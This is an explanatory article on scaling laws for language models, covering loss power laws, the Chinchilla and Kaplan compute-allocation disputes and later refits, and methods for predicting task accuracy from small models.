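# Scaling Laws for AI Capabilities and Risks, from Single Tasks to Society

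## What is a scaling law, and at what levels could one hold?

In artificial intelligence, a scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a system's performance to the resources used to build it. These are usually the size of the model, the amount of data it learns from and the amount of computation used in training, called compute. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) traces the study of such trends to work by Hestness and colleagues in 2017. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues showed that the error of language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, falls predictably as model size, dataset size and compute increase.

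Developers use the formula to predict how a large model will perform before paying to train it. They train several much smaller models and fit a curve to the results. This works well for predicting a language model's average error in predicting text, but less consistently for its score on a particular test. Researchers have far less evidence about how much a model speeds up the people who use it, or how it affects employment or crime.

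### Loss, compute and the shape of the curve

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, writes it as

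L = −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎)

where N is the number of tokens, wᵢ is the token at position i and w₍<ᵢ₎ is everything before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that always gave it one tenth would have a loss of 2.30. Lower is better.

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Training tokens are the text it learns from. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, commonly approximated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For example, Marin's *About Delphi* lists just under 25 billion parameters and 628 billion tokens for the largest model in Delphi, a set of models that the Marin community built to study scaling. Six times their product is 9.4 × 10²², close to the stated budget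 of 10²³ FLOP.

Most scaling laws for loss are power laws, relations of the form y = a·xᵇ. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b·log x, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Multiplying x by ten always multiplies y by the same factor, wherever on the line one starts. Loss cannot fall to zero, though, because even a perfect predictor could not know how every sentence will continue. The usual formula therefore adds a constant:

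L(C) = E + a·C⁻ᵇ

C is training compute, E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of scale removes, and the remaining term is the reducible loss. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, which cuts it by about 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a million. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage. If E were 1.8 and the total loss were 2.3, a tenfold increase in compute would bring the total to about 2.25. These values are illustrative, and the next section gives constants fitted to real models. Researchers can't observe E directly, so they infer it from the fit. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) identifies errors in that inference as the likely cause where its own extrapolations fail.

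Accuracy on a test needs a different curve, since it cannot go below 0 or above 1. Researchers often fit a sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z increases linearly with the logarithm of compute. The curve is flat near 0, steep in the middle and flat again near 1. Small models on the lower flat part all score about the same, so their scores give little information about how much compute is needed before accuracy starts to rise. Marin notes that accuracy in the Delphi models stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

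### From one model to society

A scaling law could in principle hold for any measurable result. The table lists the levels in order, with the quantity measured at each level and its inputs.

| Level | Quantity measured | Summed or averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Nats per token | Every token in a large body of text |
| One task | Accuracy, or share of attempts that succeed | The questions in one test |
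| Average over many tasks | Mean score, or a capability index (one score per model, computed from many tests) | Many tests |
| A person working with AI | Uplift: how much better people do a task with the system than without it | The people in a trial |
| All uses of a deployed system | Rate or number of events, such as harmful answers per million conversations | Every conversation |
| Economy and society | Output per hour, wages, employment, losses from fraud | Workers, firms, institutions |

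Loss is an average over an enormous number of small predictions, so moving from loss to a single task narrows what is measured, and the amount of averaging does not grow steadily down the table. From the fourth row on, the result also depends on factors outside the model, such as what people ask of it, how skilled they are, and how firms reorganise around it. A scaling law based only on training compute would have to hold these factors fixed or model them separately.

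A scaling law may not keep its form from one level to the next. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues studied language models that get many attempts at each problem and succeed if any attempt is right. If each attempt at a problem has a chance p of success, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. The researchers confirmed this for individual problems. Over a whole set of problems, however, the negative logarithm of the average success rate follows a power law in k, which falls much more slowly. Both can be true if the set contains enough problems with a very small p, because the easy problems are solved within a few attempts and the remaining failures come from harder and harder ones. Applying the exponential from single problems to the whole set would therefore give badly wrong predictions for large numbers of attempts.

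An average can also follow a smooth curve while the gaps between its parts grow. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) describes 255 models trained to study this, and fits separate terms for the initial gap between two groups of text and for how fast each improves with scale. One case compares English from different regions of the world.

### Fit, extrapolation and forecast

People who call a capability "predictable" may mean that a curve fits past data, that the curve predicts the performance of larger models held out of the fit, or that someone published the prediction before the result existed. These claims differ considerably in strength.

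A good fit is the weakest evidence for a scaling law. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a sigmoid with six adjustable numbers to test scores that had already been collected, with an average error of about 3 percentage points. Such a fit is useful for describing the data, but a flexible enough curve will pass near almost any data. The equation, the training set-up and the optimisation method can each change the fitted law. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed the field and found that earlier papers disagree on such basic matters as the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

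Extrapolation is a harder test, in which researchers fit the curve to smaller models and compare its prediction with the results of the largest models, which they set aside. *Skaling* (2026) reports error inside the range of the fitted data separately from error on larger models, on larger amounts of data, and on seven runs well beyond both, with up to 25 billion parameters. Error can be much larger in extrapolation than in the fit. On a test of school mathematics problems, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a standard law to Delphi models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP and used it to predict the accuracy of the 10²³ FLOP model. The model scored 25.9%, and the prediction was 13 points too low. (Their own method came within 3 points. It makes the test easier by mixing in the token predictions of a stronger model that has the solution in its prompt, and fits one law to the scores at many levels of that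 help.) Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that standard confidence intervals are also too narrow at compute budgets outside the fitted range.

A forecast, strictly speaking, is recorded before the result is known. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the model card of a smaller Delphi model, reports one that came within 0.2% of the largest run's final loss, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. *Meta Models* (2026) later applied a different method to the seven largest Delphi runs and got an average error of 0.0093 nats, about half the 0.0182 of the Delphi team's prior forecast. This was an extrapolation rather than a forecast because the outcomes were already available. Researchers who can see the outcomes may unintentionally choose a method that fits them.

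A scaling law in compute can also be confused with a trend over calendar time. The law describes how performance improves with more training compute under a given recipe, while the trend also reflects growing budgets, better algorithms and better data. Suppose a score rises by 6 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and developers increase compute tenfold every two years. The score then rises by 3 points a year. If developers slow to a tenfold increase every four years, the yearly gain drops to 1.5 points, although the law has not changed. Scores can also rise without more compute if the recipe improves. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) separates the two by estimating the upper edge of performance at each compute budget across many models, then checking whether that edge moves over time.

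Trends over time can still pass the strict test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which people forecast scores on five benchmarks (standard tests) related to AI research. The median forecasts were mostly close to the actual scores. Participants committed to their forecasts in advance, but they predicted scores at a given date rather than at a given compute budget.

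### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the first full statement of the problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argued that a large model's loss is highly predictable, but that nobody can predict its specific abilities, inputs and outputs. They granted that others had already made the individual points, and said their contribution was the complete picture and its consequences for policy.

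They first observe that loss falls smoothly and that performance on many tasks improves with it on average. But any single task is a tiny part of everything a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while the whole changes slowly. They compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average of a season. The comparison explains scatter around an average well, but it is less useful for explaining a long flat stretch followed by a leap. The authors concede that it is unclear when or why leaps happen.

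They give three examples of such leaps, all from earlier papers:

- GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time in every version below 6 billion parameters. The 13-billion version managed 8% and the 175-billion version 80%.
- Versions of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and language understanding where guessing gives 25%. The full model, at 280 billion, scored 60%.
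- Among Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that solved a given problem went from 6% to 13% when the size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

Three selected cases cannot show how common such abrupt jumps are. The paper offers what it calls an anecdotal impression that they occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare. The data also include few model sizes in the region where each jump occurs. A later section covers the dispute over whether such emergent abilities are partly a product of the scoring.

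Another difficulty is that models accept open-ended inputs, so an ability may go unnoticed until somebody types the right request. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could steer it to any topic they liked. In one experiment, researchers had language models predict whether defendants would reoffend, a use the researchers themselves consider illegitimate. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and compared the models with COMPAS, a commercial risk score. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS. When the prompt stated race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones; the ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. The model wasn't built for this task, and nobody would have found the bias without thinking to try it.

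Some harms did scale smoothly. The toxicity of generated text (rude or disrespectful language, as scored by an automatic classifier) rose steadily with model size, so a smooth, predictable trend is not necessarily a beneficial one.

Ganguli and colleagues concluded from these observations that predictable average returns make large models a safer investment, so more organisations will build and deploy them, but that these organisations will be unable to foresee the consequences because part of the models' behaviour is unpredictable. As evidence, they show that announcements of models of GPT-3's size spiked about a year after GPT-3. The timing fits their account, but it would also fit imitation, and they list prestige among the motives. Their step from models to society is plausible, but they did not measure it.

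Later work disagrees about how unpredictable single tasks are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that, with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law in compute describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests. The results may differ largely because Krajewski and colleagues controlled the training of their own models, whereas Lourie and colleagues pooled other people's experiments. Lourie and colleagues also found that seemingly harmless changes in set-up could alter the trend completely.

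### Who needs the predictions

Developers need scaling laws to decide how large a model to train and on how much data. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi estimate that decisions based on loss forecasts cost hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Ganguli and colleagues, developers can also use scaling laws to check whether a design change still helps at larger scale, and to compare models of different sizes on a common footing. If a bigger model does no better than a smaller one, that suggests a bug. A scaling law for loss is enough for most of these purposes. A developer's safety team also needs scaling laws for particular tasks, because it has to know at what scale a dangerous ability will appear.

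Regulators face the same question when they decide which models need testing before release and what the tests should look for. If they apply a rule only above a fixed amount of training compute, they are assuming that danger grows with compute in a roughly known way. For systems already in use, they also need to know how often something goes wrong across all conversations.

Economists want to know how better models affect output, wages and employment, so that governments can plan for retraining or lost tax revenue. Ganguli and colleagues took a small step in this direction by testing language models as film recommenders, with no training for the task. The error in predicted ratings fell smoothly with size, from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. Extending the curve, they estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters, more than 4,500 times as many as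 GPT-3, to match the best specialised system's error of 0.82. That forecast gives a firm a reason not to invest in such a model, but an economist would need a further law relating rating error to the money the recommendations earn.

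## How well can a model's loss be predicted?

The Delphi forecast shows how accurately researchers can now predict loss, but early attempts had more problems. The two most influential scaling laws for loss led to contradictory recommendations on how large a model to build, and the later one was published with faulty constants.

### Making the law

To make a loss law, researchers vary both the size of their small models and the amount of training text. Most later work fits the results with the form that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, made popular:

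L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The values of E, A, B, α and β come from the fit.

Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They chose the constants that brought the logarithm of the predicted loss closest to the logarithm of the measured loss, with an error measure that gives outliers little weight. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

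L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats.

These are the dimensions of Chinchilla, the model the team built to test its law. It has more than four times as many parameters as the largest model used to fit the law.

### Splitting a compute budget

The same formula tells a developer how to divide a fixed budget between a larger model and more text. Training compute is about C = 6ND, so D = C/(6N). Substituting this leaves only N to choose:

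L(N) = E + A/Nᵅ + B·(6N/C)ᵝ

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises, because a larger model leaves enough compute for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition by N gives

αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ.

At the best split, then, the two penalties are equal once each is multiplied by its exponent. Solving for N and D gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

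If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so a hundredfold increase in compute should go into a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as many tokens. With the optimal allocation, the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The published constants give it a loss of 1.99 nats, of which 0.05 comes from the size of the model and 0.25 from the shortage of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for Gopher's budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained Chinchilla, at the upper end of that range, with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher, and had a lower error on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of text. The team warned that some of the test text may have been in Chinchilla's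 training data, which was over four times as large as Gopher's. With only these two large runs to compare, the experiment supports the advice on model size more firmly than the exact shape of the curve.

### Errors in the published constants

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. They took the lowest loss that any model had reached at each level of compute, they compared models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets, and they fitted the formula above. The first two methods gave N growing as C to the power 0.50 and 0.49, but the formula gave 0.46. This small difference compounds over large increases in compute.

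In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found out why by recovering 240 data points from the colours and positions of the dots in one of the original paper's graphs and repeating the fit. The original optimisation had stopped too early because the DeepMind team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, as members of the team later confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse still, inflating the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

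The table shows what each set of constants gives for Chinchilla.

| Constants | E | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Published, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The predictions lie within 3% of one another, but a 3% error in total loss can be as large as the gain from ten times the compute. Most of the loss is irreducible, so the gains from scale are small. With the refitted constants, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.178). Ten times the compute would therefore lower Chinchilla's loss by about 0.05 nats, which is roughly the gap between the bottom two rows.

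The gap also widens with scale. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 21.2 trillion tokens, the unrounded original constants give a predicted loss of 1.79 nats and the refitted ones give 1.88. With unlimited parameters and text, the two fits differ by 0.12 nats.

According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the faulty constants also changed the advice, implying about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained with 20. The refitted formula implies about 20, which agrees with the other two methods. The original paper also reported that the exponent for N lay between 0.454 and 0.455, a range so narrow that establishing it would have taken some 600,000 training runs. Individual constants remain uncertain even in the refit, where B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. Such a fit can still predict well near its data because errors in different constants can offset each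 other.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original method and results in various ways and confirmed the central advice, the recommended split.

### Kaplan's law and Chinchilla's

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), published two years before Chinchilla, made a quite different recommendation. It fitted power laws with no irreducible loss to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. When only model size limited performance, loss followed (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The proportions of the network hardly mattered at a given size.

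"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" implied that the best model size N grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens D as C^0.27, where C is compute. On this view, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens. Under Chinchilla's law, both should grow about 3.2 times. The earlier advice influenced the size of GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

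Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their recommended split differed from Kaplan and colleagues' because of the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, so they measured the loss of shorter runs before the learning rate had come down. In later experiments, this had little effect on the recommended split.

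*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced much of the conflict to how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table of numbers that turns each token into a vector. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model but about half of one with 20 million parameters. Leaving them out bends the curve at small sizes, where Kaplan and colleagues had most of their data. To check this, Pearce and Song generated artificial results from Chinchilla's formula for models in Kaplan's size range, removed the embeddings from the count, and fitted a power law. They got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on whose constants they used, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

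Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, investigated the discrepancy with over 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, which a correction for batch size had lowered to 0.73. They then changed the set-up one step at a time. The table gives the exponent of N after each step on two collections of web text.

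| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up reproduced | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Compute of the last layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned for each model size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Omitting it understates the compute per token by about 10% in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. Warmup is the opening stretch of a run, in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues set it to about 1.6 billion tokens for all models. Small models needed more text than they otherwise would have to finish warmup, which made large models look like the better use of additional compute.

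Counting accounts for 38% to 48% of the total change in this table, so Pearce and Song's simple explanation is incomplete. Their five models had at most 4.6 million parameters, while Porian and colleagues tested a far wider range. Both teams still end up near one half, and both blame choices that distort small models much more than large ones.

### How small can the models be?

The distortion matters to anyone who wants to avoid large experiments by fitting a law to tiny models. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and concluded that laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable. They also found that only 13 of the papers had trained models with more than 2 billion parameters, and that the field had no consensus on how far one can extend a law beyond its data. Many of the papers would be hard to check, because only 19 came with analysis code and 23 didn't describe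 how the researchers had optimised the fit.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that poor tuning is at fault. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with 268 million. At each size they tried different hyperparameters, which are settings such as learning rate that developers choose before training, and kept the best result. With 4 tries per size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit reliably, and with 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. The prediction at the test size was accurate only with 256 tries.

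Small models need so much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries only a few settings will record losses that are too high for the small models and roughly right for the large ones, so the fitted curve will be too steep and overstate how much scale reduces loss. Porian and colleagues saw the same pattern when their corrections lowered the loss substantially at small scales and only marginally at larger ones.

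This much tuning is practical because a single run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, if tokens grow in proportion to parameters. Other choices mattered less. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters, and each gave a reasonable law. Lowering the learning rate during training cut the squared error on the test models by 98%, though a law was recognisable without it. Porian and colleagues found that this decay hardly changes the best ratio of parameters to tokens, but it can still change the loss a model reaches, so the two results are consistent.

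This result weakens the survey's conclusion but does not overturn it. The test models were only eight times larger than the largest in the fit, and the researchers warn against extrapolating much further. When they fitted curves separately to different samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther away, mainly because each sample gave a different irreducible loss. They also compared two places to put the normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal values in a workable range. Which design looked better at larger sizes depended on a small difference in irreducible loss, which cannot be observed. The currently less popular design eventually did better at sizes beyond those tested if each design had its own irreducible loss, but never caught up if both shared the same one.

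The accuracy of a fit depends on which models it includes as well as how many. If every model has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so that D = kN, the data term B/Dᵝ becomes a constant divided by Nᵝ. The parameter and data terms are then both powers of N, and if their exponents are similar, the fit can barely separate them. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted laws to such models and tested them on models with other ratios. Chinchilla's formula explained 78% of the variation in loss on average, and Kaplan's explained 50%.

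Developers need predictions at other ratios of training tokens to parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists about 1,875 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3, almost a hundred times Chinchilla's ratio. A small model trained for very long costs more to train than a compute-optimal model with the same loss, but it is cheaper to run.

The formula itself may also need changing. Chinchilla's version adds the two penalties, which assumes that a shortage of text hurts small and large models equally. *Skaling* uses separate exponents for size and data and lets the two interact, as they do in Kaplan's formula. On one set of runs, its error on larger models was about a third of that of Chinchilla's formula. On the most distant runs, which exceeded the fitted range in both size and data, the two formulas had almost equal errors when fitted to the full grid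 of smaller runs. When they were fitted to only an L-shaped part of that grid, the new formula's error was about a sixth of that of Chinchilla's.

### Why does loss follow a power law?

None of this explains why the curve should be a power law. Researchers have proposed several explanations, including that models learn separate skills one by one. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes a geometric one.

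A language model represents each token or concept as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The width is at most several thousand, while the vocabulary alone has tens of thousands of tokens. At most m vectors of length m can all be at right angles to one another, so if a model of width m represents more than m things, some of their vectors must overlap. Researchers call this overlap superposition.

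The three physicists studied superposition in a toy model trained to compress a list of features into m numbers and then reconstruct the list. The features occur with different frequencies, and a setting called weight decay controls how many of them the model represents. With weak superposition, the model stores roughly the m most common features and ignores the rest. Its loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/iˢ, with s greater than 1, that total shrinks as 1/m^(s−1). The loss follows a power law here only because the frequencies do, and the exponent depends on the data.

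With strong superposition, the model stores every feature, and the error comes from interference between overlapping vectors. Among many unit vectors in m dimensions, where m is the model's width, the largest squared overlap between any two is at least about 1/m. The error grows with the square of the overlap, so the loss falls as 1/m, and doubling the width halves it. In the toy model, this held for a wide range of feature frequencies, which would explain why different models trained on different text have such similar curves.

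The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* summarises the team's comparison with real systems, four families of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The team found that overlaps in these models shrink as 1/m. The loss was inversely proportional to the width to the power 0.91, or 0.88 in Chinchilla's data, where the theory predicts a power of 1. The theory also roughly matches Chinchilla's formula. If a model's depth grows in proportion to its width, its number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of the width, so a loss proportional to 1/m is also proportional to 1/N^(1/3). The exponent 1/3 is close to the fitted values of α, 0.34 and 0.35.

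The agreement is good, but it covers only part of the loss. The toy model has no transformer layers, the stacked components that do most of a language model's processing. It also reconstructs its input, whereas a language model predicts the next token. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* later attributed separate parts of the loss to depth and training time. Different causes can also produce similar exponents, so the match alone cannot rule out the rival explanations.

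The theory makes a testable prediction. Once a model's width equals its vocabulary size, interference between tokens should vanish and the power law should break down. Chinchilla has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000. If depth grew in proportion to width, a larger version would reach that width at about 4 trillion parameters.

### Where the law stops holding

Scarce text is the most obvious limit. The formula assumes that developers can always find more tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. If the supply stops growing, the data term stops falling, whatever the size of the model. With the refitted constants, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.95 nats, barely below the 1.97 predicted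 for Chinchilla. Developers can train on the same text several times, but Hoffmann and colleagues never did so in their runs, and loss follows a different pattern when text is repeated. Some papers in Li and colleagues' survey therefore add terms that count each repetition for less than the last.

Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that, on a log-log plot, the best model size falls below a straight line at high compute budgets, so their power law may overestimate how large models should be.

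Changing the training data or the architecture can invalidate a scaling law's constants. Kaplan and colleagues point out that some of their constants depend on the vocabulary and tokenization, and have no fundamental meaning. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which better data lowered the optimal number of training tokens per parameter. A developer who makes such a change may therefore have to train a new set of small models and fit the law again.

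Refitting a scaling law at small scale won't account for an improvement whose value depends on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. In his invented numbers, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A team that tested it only on small models might reject it, and a law fitted to the old design would predict too high a loss for a large model built with the new one. Whether an advantage grows or shrinks with scale has to be measured for each method. Hoffmann and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the advantage of mixture of experts shrank as models grew, though they suspected that the experiment had understated the advantage by training every model on the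 same number of tokens.

Scale dependence also makes algorithmic progress harder to measure. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. To separate the effect of the new methods from that of the additional compute, the company would have to train the new design on the old budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods could match that smaller model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient at that scale. Davidson needs the second figure to judge how fast AI systems could improve their own algorithms without more hardware. He guesses that companies compare their methods often enough to keep the two figures close, and asks them to publish the data needed to check this.

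## Can a score on a particular task be predicted before training?

To predict a test score, researchers usually forecast the model's loss and then add a second fit that converts loss into accuracy, because even an accurate loss forecast doesn't show how many questions the model will answer correctly. This method has predicted scores to within 2 points on some well-known tests, using small models that together took about 1% of the compute of the large models. Other predictions have been far off, and researchers disagree about how many tasks follow a predictable curve.

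### From loss to accuracy

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) detail the two-step method for multiple-choice tests. They place each possible answer after the question and measure the model's loss on that answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The answer with the lowest loss counts as the model's choice. The task loss is this loss on the correct answer, averaged over the test.

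They fit the task loss of small models with Chinchilla's formula, using separate constants for each test. They then fit a sigmoid that turns task loss into accuracy. With the signs arranged so that k is positive, it is

Acc(L) = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

Here b is the score from guessing, a + b is the highest score the curve can reach, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between those two scores, and k is the steepness of the curve. Putting a large model's size and number of training tokens into the loss formula gives a predicted loss, and putting that loss into the sigmoid gives a predicted score.

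An error in the predicted loss changes the predicted score most for models in the middle of the accuracy range, even if the sigmoid is exactly right. Suppose a test has four options per question, so accuracy runs from 25% to 100%, with b = 0.25 and a = 0.75, and let k = 10. The curve is steepest at L₀, where accuracy is 62.5% and the slope is ak/4, or 1.875 per unit of loss. At that point, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss moves the predicted score by almost 4 points. At a loss 0.3 higher, accuracy is about 29% and the same error moves the score by only 0.7 points.

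The sigmoid may well be wrong, because small models often sit on its flat part. Far above L₀, the formula reduces to

Acc(L) − b ≈ a·e^(kL₀)·e^(−kL),

so the data determine the product a·e^(kL₀) but not a and L₀ separately. Suppose one test has a ceiling of 100% and an L₀ of 0.60, and another has a ceiling of 62.5% and an L₀ of 0.67. For models with a loss of 0.9 or more, the two curves differ by less than 0.2 points, which no one could detect in practice. At a loss of 0.5, the first gives 80% and the second 57%. Bhagia and colleagues deal with this by adding an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy. That forces the curve towards 100%, which is reasonable for a test with no faulty questions.

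### How accurate are the predictions?

Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to predict the scores of two versions of OLMo 2, an open language model. One version has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, which took about 80 times as much compute as the largest of the small models. The other has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens, which took about 200 times as much.

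On four of eight tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of common sense about everyday events), the predictions for both target models were within 2 points of the actual scores. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. The team compared several versions of the method on these same two models, so the result is an extrapolation, as defined earlier, rather than a forecast.

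The worst result was on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the predicted task loss was off by 7.0%, and the sigmoid was off by 7.6% even when given the true loss. Together, these errors made the predicted accuracy 16.9% too low, as a share of the true score. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions that the team left out of its eight tasks because the results were noisy, the predicted loss was off by 11.4% and the sigmoid by 4.3%, but the final prediction was off by only 1.8% because the two errors largely cancelled out. An accurate final prediction therefore doesn't prove that either fit was good.

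Developers can get some warning that a prediction may be wrong. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss of their largest small model fluctuated over its last ten saved versions. Across ten tests, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the sigmoid's error for the 7-billion-parameter model. Scores on short tests are also hard to predict because of sampling error. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, so the score of a model with a true success rate of 50% would have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points even if the scaling law were perfect.

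The prediction error also depends on the choice of loss. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the task loss with the loss on ordinary web text, the error fell from 16.9% to 1.4% on ARC Challenge but rose from 1.4% to 4.5% on HellaSwag. Someone predicting a new model's score would not know in advance which loss to use. The team recommends the task loss as a general rule, since the web text may happen to resemble some tests and not others.

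Meta used a similar method to predict the ARC Challenge accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It fitted the loss on correct answers to training compute, then fitted a sigmoid from that loss to accuracy. Its small runs used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, and the large model used 3.8 × 10²⁵, 3,800 times as much as the largest small run. Meta describes the prediction as only slightly too low, but does not state the size of the error in the text.

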